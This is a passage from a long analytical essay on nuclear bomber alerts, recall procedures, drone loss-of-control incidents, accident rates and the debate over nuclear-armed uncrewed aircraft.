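The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 tested the bombers' other advantage, that commanders can ready them and then stand them down. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system at North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

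On June 3, 1980, a faulty computer chip made displays show a changing number of approaching missiles. SAC had its bomber crews board their aircraft and start their engines. According to the Senate report that Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater wrote that October, the officers on duty became suspicious because the displays in different command posts did not agree. The crews then shut down their engines. The same fault produced another false warning three days later.

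No armed bomber took off in either case, so these incidents provide no evidence about recalling bombers in flight. They do show the value of a step toward war, such as starting engines, that commanders can reverse within minutes. People in the command posts made the judgements that mattered. The bomber crews followed orders, and a remote operator could start and stop an engine just as well.

### Bombers over Korea and the Arctic

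In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were supervising the trimming of a tree in the Demilitarized Zone. Three days later the United States sent troops back to cut the tree down while B-52s flew up the peninsula with fighter escorts and an aircraft carrier waited offshore. The North Koreans did not interfere, and Kim Il Sung sent a message of regret. The effect of the bombers cannot be separated from that of the other forces involved.

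Later flights produced fewer clear results. In March 2013, two B-2s flew from Missouri and dropped dummy bombs on a South Korean range. Kim Jong Un responded the next day by ordering rocket units to stand ready. Bartman recounts that the United States repeatedly sent B-1s from Guam in 2017 after North Korean missile tests. B-1s have not carried nuclear weapons since the 1990s, so these aircraft threatened a conventional attack, whatever North Korea believed.

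On September 23, 2017, B-1 bombers flew farther north off the North Korean coast than any American bomber or fighter had so far in the 21st century. South Korean intelligence officials told legislators that North Korea apparently failed to detect them. North Korea learned of the flight because the Pentagon announced it. The North Korean foreign minister then claimed a right to shoot down American bombers outside the country's airspace. North Korea tested another intercontinental missile that November.

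Bombers also returned to the Arctic after Russia annexed Crimea. On April 1, 2015, four B-52s flew from the United States toward Russia over the North Pole and the North Sea, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They turned around at the points from which they could have launched cruise missiles. In August 2016, six bombers flew a larger exercise with 24 tankers, on routes resembling those of the 1960s airborne alert. The aim was to deter an attack on NATO members. Russia did not attack any of them, but it might not have attacked even without the flights.

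Researchers have tried to get around this problem by comparing many cases. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, a large statistical study published in 2020 by Bryan Frederick and colleagues at the research organization RAND, found the most consistent signs of deterrence where the United States stationed heavy ground forces, such as tank units, and little evidence for air and naval forces. This may be because aircraft and ships can leave as quickly as they came, or because forces that move so often are hard to study. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser reported in 2014 that a formal alliance with a nuclear power helped deter attacks, but that stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory had no measurable additional effect.

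Reassuring an ally is a different task. Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg argued in *Trivial Tripwires?* (2022) that allies judge a deployment both by the fighting power it adds and by the commitment it shows. On that view, a visiting bomber adds considerable fighting power but shows little commitment, since it usually leaves the same day. Governments also tend to send bombers when a situation is already dangerous, which can make the flights look less effective than they are. None of these three studies isolates the effect of bombers from that of other forces, let alone the effect of nuclear-armed bombers. The case that visible bombers deter rests mainly on officials' beliefs, and the measurements so far give it weak support.

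### Crashes, and bombers caught on the ground

SAC's history wrongly states that its alert operations ran "without incident" until January 1966. In January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its crew and dropping two hydrogen bombs. A Sandia weapons engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding. That March, another armed B-52 ran out of fuel and crashed near Yuba City, California.

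The accident SAC counted as the first happened on January 17, 1966, when a B-52 collided with its tanker near Palomares, Spain, killing seven people. The conventional explosives in two of the four bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, and crews shipped 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. Searchers took almost three months to find the fourth bomb, which had fallen into the sea.

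In January 1968, a B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The explosives in its four bombs detonated and spread plutonium across the ice. SAC's history understates the damage when it mentions a recovery team that removed the weapons and "all possible traces of radioactive material". The crash also caused a political crisis in Denmark, which officially barred nuclear weapons from its territory.

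SAC ended the airborne alert soon afterwards. According to SAC's history, the two accidents contributed to the decision but would not have been enough by themselves. The flights had become too expensive, and the new silo-based missiles could survive and respond without them. More than 90 percent of those missiles were on alert at any time, and they cost much less to operate than bombers.

U.S. bombers stayed on ground alert until the end of the Cold War. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered them to stand down, and by the following afternoon ground crews at twelve bases had begun unloading the last 40 or so. Strategic Air Command could still have made its bombers ready within 24 hours. No president is known to have put them back on continuous alert since.

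Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on June 1, 2025, showed how little warning bombers on the ground might get. Its security service had hidden small drones in trucks and driven them close to the bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones flew out of the trucks and struck bombers parked in the open, including Tu-95s, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that closer to 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed.

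Even a crew on alert would have had trouble escaping. *The mentor in the cockpit* (Bartman, 2026), a profile of a B-52 pilot, reports that crews in a practice alert can reach their aircraft and take off in five or six minutes. A drone launched from a truck outside the fence needs less time to reach the bombers. The attack strengthens the argument for keeping some bombers in the air or scattering them among many airfields, but removing the crew does not protect a bomber parked on the ground.

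### Recall on a 9,000-kilometre flight

A bomber gives its leaders much more time than a missile does. A B-52 can fly about 14,000 kilometres without refuelling, so it could reach a target 9,000 kilometres away, though it might need a tanker to get home. At 850 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner, the flight there would take about 10.6 hours. An intercontinental missile would cover the same distance in about 30 minutes.

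Suppose, for illustration, that the crew's turn-back point is 4,000 kilometres from base and that the bomber carries cruise missiles with a range of 2,500 kilometres.

| Part of the flight | Distance | Time | If no further message arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to turn-back point | 4,000 km | 4.7 hours | The crew turns for home |
| Turn-back point to missile launch, after a valid attack order | 2,500 km | 2.9 hours | The crew continues and attacks |
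| Cruise missile to target | 2,500 km | 2.9 hours | The missile continues |

Leaders could stop the attack for about 7.6 hours, or for nearly the full 10.6 if the bomber carried gravity bombs and flew all the way to the target. They could not stop the missile after launch, which matters more than its speed, about twenty times the bomber's.

The first 4.7 hours are much safer than the rest. If the radio fails before the attack order arrives, the bomber returns home, but if it fails afterwards, the bomber cannot be recalled and the attack goes ahead. Designers could make the bomber turn back in the second case too by requiring a repeated signal to continue, but then an enemy could stop a lawful attack by jamming the signal.

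The time is also less useful if enemy missiles are already on their way. They will land within half an hour and may hit the president and the radio stations that would send the attack order. In that case, the bombers would survive for hours and then turn back because nobody was left to order the attack. Recall helps most when the alarm is false or when leaders want to threaten an attack without having decided on one.

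### What the crew added

Nothing in the table requires a crew. The bombers fly slowly because of their engines, and software could apply the turn-back rule. The Air Force gave that job to crews in 1958 because no computer could have flown the mission.

Burr quotes Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot, who recalled that no electronic lock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. In hindsight, Clawson was amazed by SAC's "total reliance" on its crews' integrity. No crew is known to have abused that trust, but crews were a possible source of unauthorized attack as well as a safeguard against it. Coded locks later reduced that risk.

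Keeping bombers on alert also took many crews, which is part of the case for removing them. When SAC expanded ground alert in 1961, it needed 1.8 crews for each aircraft. By November 1969, the Vietnam War had taken so many crews that SAC could not have put 66 of the bombers in its war plan on alert. Remote operators need rest too, though they can work in shifts.

A computer can authenticate an attack order by checking its code, but a crew might also be suspicious if the order came when nothing else suggested a war. There is no public record of a bomber crew in flight rejecting or accepting a false attack order. The best-known American near miss of this kind involved fighters. Sagan reports that in October 1962 a mistaken alarm sent pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors in Wisconsin toward the runway. They believed that war had begun and would have taken off if an officer had not driven out,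 flashing his lights, to stop them.

The evidence for crews is better when it comes to judgement in an emergency. According to the Pentagon's later summary of nuclear accidents, the aircraft commander at Yuba City stayed aboard after the others had bailed out, steered the bomber away from a populated area, and jumped at about 4,000 feet. The pilot profiled by Bartman once had an engine fire on takeoff during an exercise, and his crew dealt with it.

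Other accidents began with the crew. The Thule fire started when foam cushions that a crew member had put near a heating vent ignited. An uncrewed aircraft would have had no cushions and little need for heat. The bomber that strayed toward Soviet territory in August 1962 did so because of a crew error. But counting crashes alone would underrate the crews, because accident reports cover dramatic failures more than the small faults that crews corrected.

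No American bomber crew has received an order to use a nuclear weapon since 1945, so nobody knows how many would disobey one that seemed mad or illegal. The Air Force has selected and trained crews to comply. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A Full Retaliatory Response*, a former B-52 crew member recalled that his six-man crew in the early 1980s was willing to fly a mission "from which we would likely not return". In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

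The strongest case for having a crew who can refuse to fire comes from a Soviet submarine. On October 27, 1962, American warships near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to force the B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some who were aboard, the exhausted captain thought that war might have started and ordered the torpedo readied, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer, talked him out of it. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing. If this version is right, Arkhipov prevented a nuclear attack that the captain had nearly launched. A machine without authority to fire on its own would not have come close to launching one, so nobody would have had to talk it out of firing.

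A state that sends its pilots toward an enemy shows that it is willing to lose them, which it cannot show with an uncrewed bomber. Most of the flights described here showed this only weakly. The B-52s of October 1969 circled over Alaska, and the crews of the 1960s were in more danger from accidents involving their own aircraft and tankers than from Soviet fighters. The risk of attack was greater near North Korea, but even there a loss would not necessarily have brought retaliation. In April 1969, North Korean fighters shot down a US Navy surveillance aircraft over the Sea of Japan with 31 Americans aboard. Nixon considered an air strike but instead sent warships and resumed the flights with escorts.

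## What the flight record of uncrewed aircraft shows about control

Nuclear-armed drones have no flight record, but large drones carrying cameras, missiles and conventional bombs have flown millions of hours, mostly for the United States. Their record gives some idea of how operators lose control of such an aircraft, what it does next, and who recovers the wreckage.

### Flying by satellite

Two crews usually share a long MQ-9 Reaper flight. One sits near the runway and handles takeoff and landing over a direct radio link, which works only while the antenna has a clear line of sight to the aircraft. A mission crew flies the rest by satellite, often from another continent. When a Reaper crashed in the Middle East on August 31, 2025, its pilot and sensor operator belonged to a squadron at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation*.

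The satellites sit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A command travels up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, and the picture showing its effect returns the same way, for a total of about 144,000 kilometres. That takes nearly half a second at the speed of light, and the equipment adds more delay. The delay matters little in cruise but a great deal in the last seconds before touchdown, so a local crew traditionally lands the aircraft. Some drones avoid the problem by flying themselves. Operators of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft, give it a route and commands by keyboard and mouse, and it takes off and lands on its own. One flew nonstop from California to Australia in April 2001.

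A large drone can keep flying after it loses its control link. It typically waits a set time in case the fault clears, then follows a route that the crew loaded beforehand to a holding point near a friendly airfield. Its transponder can broadcast code 7400 to warn air traffic controllers. At the holding point, the local crew tries to take control of it by direct radio and land it. If that fails, a drone that can land itself may do so, and others circle until they run out of fuel or fly to a place where a crash will do little harm.

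Flying home on a stored route after losing the link is close to the turn-back rule that US bomber crews followed, and drones have done it many times. It depends on the software working and on the drone's crew keeping the route up to date, since an old route may lead through a mountain or across a border. In August 2010, a Navy Fire Scout, an unarmed helicopter drone, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning for home, and it flew 23 miles toward Washington and into restricted airspace before its operators regained control.

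In September 2009, an armed Reaper caused a more serious emergency when it stopped responding over Afghanistan and held a course that would have taken it out of the country. An American fighter hit its engine with a missile, and the operators regained contact as it came down and steered it into a mountainside. The Americans could bring it down this way because a fighter was nearby and the Reaper carried only conventional weapons. If it had carried a nuclear bomb, the United States would have had to choose between shooting down its own weapon and letting it fly into another country.

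### Jamming and false signals

Jamming drowns a signal in noise, while spoofing substitutes a false signal for the real one. A drone's satellite control link is fairly hard to jam or spoof. Encryption keeps an enemy from sending commands the aircraft would accept, and the aircraft's dish points upward, away from jammers on the ground. An enemy can try to jam the satellite instead, which could cut off many aircraft at once.

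Satellite navigation is much easier to disrupt because its signals are faint. A GPS signal reaches the ground at about a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. With a clear line of sight, a one-watt jammer ten kilometres away would deliver more than ten thousand times as much power to a simple antenna. Military antennas can reject much of the jamming, but a stronger or closer jammer can still overwhelm them.

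An aircraft that loses GPS falls back on inertial navigation, which calculates its position from measured turns and accelerations. A good aircraft system drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, so after ten hours without a correction the aircraft could miss a runway or cross a border without detecting the error. The B-2 and some missiles can correct the drift by sighting stars, but most drones lack the equipment to do this.

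Spoofing is harder than jamming, but it can change an aircraft's flight path as well as disable it. In 2012, University of Texas engineers led by Todd Humphreys broadcast false GPS signals at a small helicopter drone hovering in New Mexico. The autopilot calculated that the drone was climbing and made it dive, and a standby pilot had to save it. The drone used the open civilian signal. Military receivers can use an encrypted signal that is much harder to forge, although an attacker might record and rebroadcast it, or jam it in the hope that the receiver will accept the civilian signal instead.

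### The stealth drone in Iran

In late 2011, Iran obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone. Martinez (2011) reported in *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* that the drone had been on a CIA mission. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said it had been flying over the west of that country when its operators lost control. Iranian officials were quoted as saying that it had entered Iran's airspace, and some reportedly claimed to have shot it down. Iranian television then showed an aircraft that looked nearly whole, which made the shootdown claim hard to believe.

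An Iranian engineer gave the Christian Science Monitor a different account, which the trade publication SecurityWeek summarized. The engineer said Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false GPS signals so that it would "land on its own where we wanted it to". They did not need to break into the control link. One person familiar with such aircraft told SecurityWeek that this was possible.

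The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) pointed out that the drone's lost-link procedure did not include landing by itself at its home base, so a false position reading there would not have been enough to make it land. For the engineer's version to be true, the Iranians would also have had to overcome whatever protection the navigation receiver had.

American officials suspected a navigation failure. They told reporters they had lost contact with the aircraft on November 29 and had no evidence of hacking, although Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) remarked that it was unclear how they would know. SecurityWeek reported that General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff, later told Reuters that the service knew the cause but would not release it, and that Iran had nothing to do with the crash.

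Both governments had reasons to mislead. Schwartz had access to the investigation but would not have wanted to confirm a weakness, while Iran had reason to boast and had already been linked to two incompatible stories. The drone's good condition fits a spoofed landing, but a light flying wing that ran out of fuel might also have glided onto flat desert without breaking up. Iran hung banners over the underside, which hid the landing gear and any damage there. The public evidence cannot settle what brought the drone down, but a fault aboard the aircraft seems somewhat more likely because it requires fewer things to have gone right for Iran.

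In both accounts, the drone lost its link and its navigation went wrong. Government Executive adds that officials had hoped the drone would destroy itself, but it did not. Iran later built drones of the same shape, and Israel shot one down in February 2018.

### Later losses, from Syria to the Persian Gulf

Many drones reported as out of control had broken down. A Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact with its operators and crashed in eastern Afghanistan after a probable short circuit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Failure Doomed Predator*. In December 2024, a Reaper flown by a crew in Missouri went down in the Mediterranean. The crew switched control stations to try to regain control, Task & Purpose reports. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that a coupling had failed and the engine was no longer turning the propeller, so switching stations could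 not have helped.

The Reaper flown from Ellsworth was 19 hours into its first flight after an engine change when a damaged wire probably shut down its fuel system. The crew tried twice to restart the engine on the way down. US forces then destroyed the wreck. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they had done the same in Syria after operators lost control of another drone of a type that can be armed, to prevent its capture. Bombing a wreck is a reasonable way to keep cameras and radios from an enemy, but bombing one that carried a nuclear weapon could scatter plutonium, as the crashes at Palomares and Thule did.

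In March 2022, during the war in Ukraine, a Soviet-era Tu-141 reconnaissance drone left Ukrainian airspace, crossed Romania and Hungary, and crashed in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. Croatian investigators concluded that it had carried a bomb. None of the three NATO members it flew over shot it down, and neither Russia nor Ukraine admitted launching it.

On October 5, 2024, a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70, a stealthy jet drone about the size of a fighter, over Ukrainian-held territory. Moscow has not explained why. Most likely, the operators had lost control and wanted to keep the aircraft from being captured, but Ukraine recovered the wreckage, including parts of a glide bomb. The S-70 resembles an uncrewed bomber more closely than a Reaper does, which makes its loss especially relevant, though it is only one case. Both armies also jam small drones so heavily that some now trail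 a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but limits their range.

On April 9, 2026, the US Navy lost an MQ-4C Triton, a relative of the Global Hawk, over the Persian Gulf during the war with Iran. The Navy, which had priced each Triton at about $238 million, classed the loss as an accident and has not published a cause. Trevithick reports in *Navy MQ-4C Triton Surveillance Drone Crash In The Middle East Finally Confirmed* that tracking data showed the drone dropping from about 50,000 feet to below 10,000. It had reportedly broadcast the code for a lost link, then the code for a general emergency. It had seemed to be heading home to Italy but was flying toward Iran when the tracking stopped. If the reports about the codes are right, a single fault may have disabled both the link and the aircraft's ability to fly, in which case a return route stored on board would not have helped.

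### What four aircraft always aloft would risk

The Air Force's worst accidents, called Class A mishaps, are those that kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft, or cost at least $2.5 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents*. In fiscal year 2023, the service had 1.18 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in crewed aircraft and 2.91 in uncrewed ones, Air Force Times (2024) reported. It lost ten aircraft that year, or 0.58 per 100,000 hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's figures show fewer Class A mishaps in 2025 than in any other year of the past decade, and preliminary data up to late May 2026 gave the lowest rate of this decade, but these figures do not separate uncrewed aircraft from crewed ones.

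Bombers fly so little that one crash changes their crash rate for years. In June 2026, a B-52 crashed at Edwards Air Force Base in California, killing airmen and civilians aboard (Air & Space Forces Magazine). The previous B-52 losses were in May 2016 and in 2008, when one crashed off Guam. If the fleet flies roughly 20,000 hours a year, three losses since the start of 2008 come to about 0.8 per 100,000 hours. With so few losses, the underlying rate could easily be as low as 0.2 or higher than 2.

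A country that keeps four aircraft in the air at all times flies 4 × 24 × 365 = 35,040 hours a year. At one loss per 100,000 hours, it should expect to lose 0.35 aircraft a year, or about one every three years. The table shows the results for the other rates. The last column gives the chance of at least one loss in a year, 1 − e^(−expected number), assuming that accidents happen independently and at a steady rate.

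| Rate used | Per 100,000 hours | Expected per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure for losses | 1.00 | 0.35 | 30% |
| All Air Force aircraft destroyed, 2023 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 18% |
| B-52s destroyed since 2008, rough estimate | 0.8 | 0.28 | 24% |
| Class A mishaps, crewed, 2023 | 1.18 | 0.41 | 34% |
| Class A mishaps, uncrewed, 2023 | 2.91 | 1.02 | 64% |

At the uncrewed rate, the patrol would have about ten serious accidents in a decade, although some of the aircraft would survive them. Crewed patrols were dangerous too. Four armed B-52s crashed on airborne alert between 1961 and 1968. If SAC usually had four to twelve bombers in the air, it lost between 0.5 and 1.6 per 100,000 flight hours, in the same range as the modern figures.

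The gap between 1.18 and 2.91 does not measure what a crew contributes to safety. A Reaper has one engine and costs roughly $16 million to $28 million, and its designers accepted risks they would not take with a bomber. Task & Purpose notes that the Air Force requires a check flight after an engine change for most crewed aircraft but not for the Reaper, and the Ellsworth Reaper crashed on its first flight after such a change. The cost threshold for a Class A mishap would instead raise a bomber's rate relative to the Reaper's, because minor damage to a B-21 could easily exceed $2.5 million, while the same damage to a Reaper would not.

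The Air Force counts accidents per flight hour, which also makes drones look safer than a count per flight would, because drones fly longer. Takeoff and landing are the riskiest parts of a flight, and a Reaper that stays up for 20 hours does both far less often per hour flown than a fighter on a three-hour sortie. At those flight lengths, the 2023 rates would mean one serious accident in about 1,700 drone flights and one in about 28,000 crewed flights. The hourly rate is more useful for a standing patrol, because commanders want hours in the air.

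Accident rates exclude aircraft shot down by an enemy. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* counted at least 35 Reapers lost in recent years by April 2026. Twelve had been lost in accidents since 2021, some through mechanical failure and others through pilot error, so moving pilots to the ground had not ended human mistakes. The Congressional Research Service later put the losses in the Iran war alone at 28, according to The Washington Times (2026), and an Air Force general told Congress in May that 135 were left in service.

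Commanders accepted these losses because nobody was aboard. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who once oversaw drone pilots, compared the losses with the rescue of a downed F-15 pilot in Iran, which President Trump said took more than a hundred aircraft. "Send in the MQ-9s every day, twice on Sunday," Cantwell told Task & Purpose. No commander would treat a nuclear-armed aircraft as expendable, so the MQ-9 Reaper's combat losses are a poor guide to how often one would be lost.

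### How long an aircraft can stay up

The case for uncrewed patrols depends partly on endurance. The longest B-2 combat flight, to Afghanistan in 2001, lasted about 44 hours. The crew had to stop before the aircraft did, so the bomber landed on the island of Diego Garcia, kept its engines running, and flew home with a fresh crew. Breaking Defense's figure of 70 hours for the mission includes the flight home.

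Drones have stayed up longer in one flight. A Reaper can fly for more than 24 hours without refuelling, and a newer version, the MQ-9B, flew for 48 in 2017. The Orion, an experimental propeller-driven drone, flew for 80 hours in December 2014. The Zephyr, a solar-powered drone, stayed up for 64 days in 2022 and 67 days in 2025, but it carries only a few kilograms, and a B61-12 bomb weighs about 375. These aircraft are all light and slow, and an uncrewed B-21 would have to refuel in the air to approach their records. This is feasible, since the Navy's X-47B, an experimental jet drone, refuelled autonomously from a tanker in April 2015, but one test is little evidence that a drone could do so in bad weather every day for years.

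A crew can also fly for a long time if the aircraft has room for enough people. In 1949, an American B-50 bomber with 14 men aboard flew around the world in 94 hours, refuelling on the way. The B-21 has only two seats. If flights lasted 72 hours instead of 24, a patrol of four aircraft would need about 490 takeoffs a year instead of 1,460. The Air Force would then launch and land live weapons less often, which would be safer, provided that the engines and other systems kept working for three days.

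### Autonomous combat aircraft by late 2026

Autonomous flight is well past the experimental stage in some tasks. On July 10, 2013, the X-47B landed itself on an aircraft carrier twice. On the next approach, it detected a fault in one of its navigation computers, diverted to an airfield ashore and landed safely. Defenders of the bomber's crew want a pilot partly to handle such faults. In 2023, machine-learning software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an ordinary F-16. Safety pilots were aboard but did not have to take over during the fights.

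The largest US effort is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, which is developing jet drones to accompany crewed fighters. The two drones are the YFQ-42A, made by General Atomics, and the YFQ-44A, made by the defence company Anduril. When the YFQ-44A first flew in October 2025, Anduril stressed that the flight was semiautonomous (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). In such a flight, people give the aircraft tasks and supervise it while software moves the controls.

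The Collaborative Combat Aircraft program moved quickly in 2026. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* reports that Anduril and General Atomics won production contracts while software companies were still competing to supply the autonomy. In June, Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* that the Air Force had chosen six companies for mission software. By September, the Air Force wanted at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032 and another 500 drones to succeed the Reaper, according to Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*.

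Singsit (2026) reported in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* that an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A in flight in October. Singsit's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, published on December 2, describes a test in which the YFQ-42 drone launched an air-to-air missile from inside its fuselage. Turkish and Australian jet drones had already destroyed target aircraft with such missiles in late 2025.

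These tests make it hard to argue that software cannot fly a combat aircraft or release a weapon from one. They are weaker evidence that it could handle a nuclear patrol. A CCA works near a crewed fighter whose pilot can redirect it, and if it fails, the Air Force loses a fairly cheap aircraft. A nuclear-armed drone might have to fly for a day or more, possibly out of contact, and then bring its weapons home. The Global Hawk carries no weapons, but its record of long flights is more relevant to such a patrol than the new fighters' record is.

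### From Reapers to a nuclear-armed aircraft

A government would build a nuclear-armed drone much more carefully than a Reaper. It would presumably have more than one engine, spare flight computers, hardened radios and navigation that does not depend on GPS. Vetted technicians would maintain it under nuclear surety rules, and planners would keep it away from air defences until a strike. Therefore, 2.91 is probably too high a forecast of its accident rate.

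The drone record may understate other dangers. Reapers have flown mostly over countries with little ability to disrupt them. Russia or China would have far more reason to study the communication links and software of an aircraft that carried nuclear weapons, and a third party might try to hack one to start a war between others. Accident rates from Afghanistan cannot be used to predict how well the aircraft would resist a capable opponent who had prepared for years.

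An uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link usually flies home. In the worst cases something else also failed, such as the navigation system, the software or an engine, and the people responsible were often hundreds or thousands of miles away. None of the incidents described here involved a drone firing a weapon on its own after losing contact. That is mildly reassuring about unauthorized release, but a drone can still come down in the wrong country without any such release.

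Flight testing could not fill the gap. To be 95 percent confident that an uncrewed bomber would crash less than once in a million hours, about an eighth of the B-52's approximate rate, the Air Force would need about three million flight hours without a crash. Four aircraft flying around the clock would take 86 years to fly that many hours. Certifiers would therefore have to rely mainly on design analysis, component tests and simulated failures, which are weakest at catching faults that nobody has thought of.

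## How nuclear-armed drones could steady or unsettle a crisis

No one has flown a nuclear-armed drone through a crisis, so predictions come from deterrence theory, the study of how one side's weapons affect the other side's reasons to attack. The aim is strategic stability, which in the narrow sense means that no state has reason to strike first. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz note a broader sense, in which nuclear-armed states do not fight each other at all. A drone patrol could improve stability in the narrow sense by keeping some weapons out of reach of a surprise attack, but it could also make fighting more likely by giving rival forces more occasions to shoot at each other.

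### The proposal for a nuclear-dedicated drone

In Armed Forces Journal's *Unmanned and nuclear* (2009), Adam Lowther, then a research professor at the Air Force Research Institute in Alabama, urged the Air Force to consider replacing its nuclear bombers with drones. He had in mind a version of the X-47B, then under development for the Navy, that would carry two B61 nuclear bombs and have no conventional role.

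The Air Force's nuclear forces were in disgrace at the time. In August 2007, airmen had mistakenly flown six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and Defense Secretary Gates later fired the service's civilian and military heads. Lowther worried more about the bombers. Only the 20 B-2s could get through modern air defences, so he thought moving bombers toward an adversary during a crisis had become less effective.

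One estimate put the cost of each drone at $150 million, compared with more than $1 billion for the crewed bomber then planned. A small drone that needed only a short runway could use more airfields, so the government could scatter its drones or move them forward to show resolve. Commanders could recall the drones before they released their weapons, send them after a mobile target, or have them wait nearby if the target was lost. A drone could also fly through radiation that might kill a pilot.

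A crewed bomber can also turn back, wait and change targets, so these abilities give little reason to prefer a drone. Lowther's best argument is dispersal, because an enemy would need many more weapons to destroy aircraft on twenty airfields than on two. But the X-47B's range was only a little over 2,000 nautical miles, so a bomber derived from it would have needed either tankers or bases fairly close to the adversary, where missiles could reach it quickly. Lowther's price estimate was also optimistic, since the Navy's Triton, an unarmed surveillance drone without stealth, later cost about that much after inflation.

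Lowther answered four objections to nuclear-armed drones. The two political ones were that President Obama wanted fewer nuclear weapons and that Washington was preoccupied with terrorism. The others were that a drone could not adapt to events its programmers had not foreseen, and that a pilot aboard gave the mission more accountability and "moral certainty". He granted that these had some merit but thought the benefits outweighed them. He also proposed a safer new warhead to address fears that terrorists might get a bomb from a crashed drone, but Congress had already cut off its funding. He did not discuss jamming, lost links or what an adversary might do if it saw such an aircraft approaching.

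Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, later made a similar proposal in Global Security Review's *AI-Empowered Collaborative Combat Aircraft Can Enhance US Nuclear Deterrence Beyond 2030*. He wants the Air Force to plan now for its new drone wingmen to carry the B61-13, a nuclear bomb meant for targets that are hard to reach. The drones could then attack through the heaviest defences without risking a crew. McGiffin quotes the strategist Herman Kahn's remark that the most convincing way to look willing is to be willing. But a government that refuses to risk two pilots may not look very willing, which could weaken the case for drones.

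Lowther has become more cautious. He and the political scientist Stephen Cimbala wrote in *The Role of Drones in Nuclear Deterrence*, published by Global Security Review, that drones might help a state's nuclear forces survive an attack but might also help a state carry out an accurate first strike. They call nuclear-armed drones "largely theoretical" and recommend treaties that would include limits on nuclear payloads for drones.

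### What longer patrols could offer

Horowitz and colleagues oppose nuclear-armed drones but give a better account of their possible benefits than Lowther did in 2009. A drone could stay up for several days, so its owner would have less reason to fear losing every weapon on the ground. It could wait closer to its targets for longer than a crewed bomber, and leaders could keep it in view of an adversary for as long as a crisis lasted. (The record they cite for an aircraft refuelled in flight, 64 days, belongs to two men who flew a Cessna over Nevada in 1958 and 1959. It says more about engines than about drones.)

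Leaders who know that some of their weapons will survive an attack can wait when a warning is ambiguous. Former Soviet officers said that Perimeter, the system that could pass launch authority to duty officers after a nuclear attack, was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to launch before they were sure. Moscow kept Perimeter secret, which would make no sense if it was meant to frighten Washington. A drone patrol could similarly reassure leaders without giving duty officers the authority to launch.

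Leaders who feel more secure might take more risks. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that when both sides feel safe from nuclear attack, they may be more willing to fight a conventional war, a problem known as the stability-instability paradox. Horowitz and his co-authors suggest, by contrast, that leaders who consider automated weapons unpredictable may be more careful in a crisis.

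Longer patrols are less obviously useful for signaling. If a state always has drones in the air, an adversary will get used to them, and its leaders will have to add aircraft or move them closer to send a new warning. Those moves strengthen the signal but also look more like preparation for an attack.

### The case against

Alexander Velez-Green took the opposite side in CNAS's *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.) He thought armed forces should automate many things, but not nuclear bombers. He was writing after the Russian outlet *Pravda* quoted unnamed officials saying that a planned hypersonic bomber would have an uncrewed version. The report was thin evidence of a Russian programme, and he acknowledged that it was unconfirmed. But Russian commanders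 have raised the idea more than once, and C4ISRNET's *Will Russia's nuclear-armed bombers in 2040 be drones?* (2020) describes a later example.

Velez-Green was also one of Horowitz's co-authors in 2019. Their paper cites his article for its worst case, in which a malfunction, or conditions the designers did not foresee, could leave a nuclear-armed aircraft out of control and put two countries on the path to nuclear war. They add that hackers might take over the aircraft.

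Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, says in Discover's *Report Tells Pentagon to Beware Nuclear Drone Bombers* that American defence circles gave nuclear-armed drones little attention because they considered them "a crazy idea". He and his colleagues at CNAS recommended that the Pentagon study the subject anyway, because other countries might disagree.

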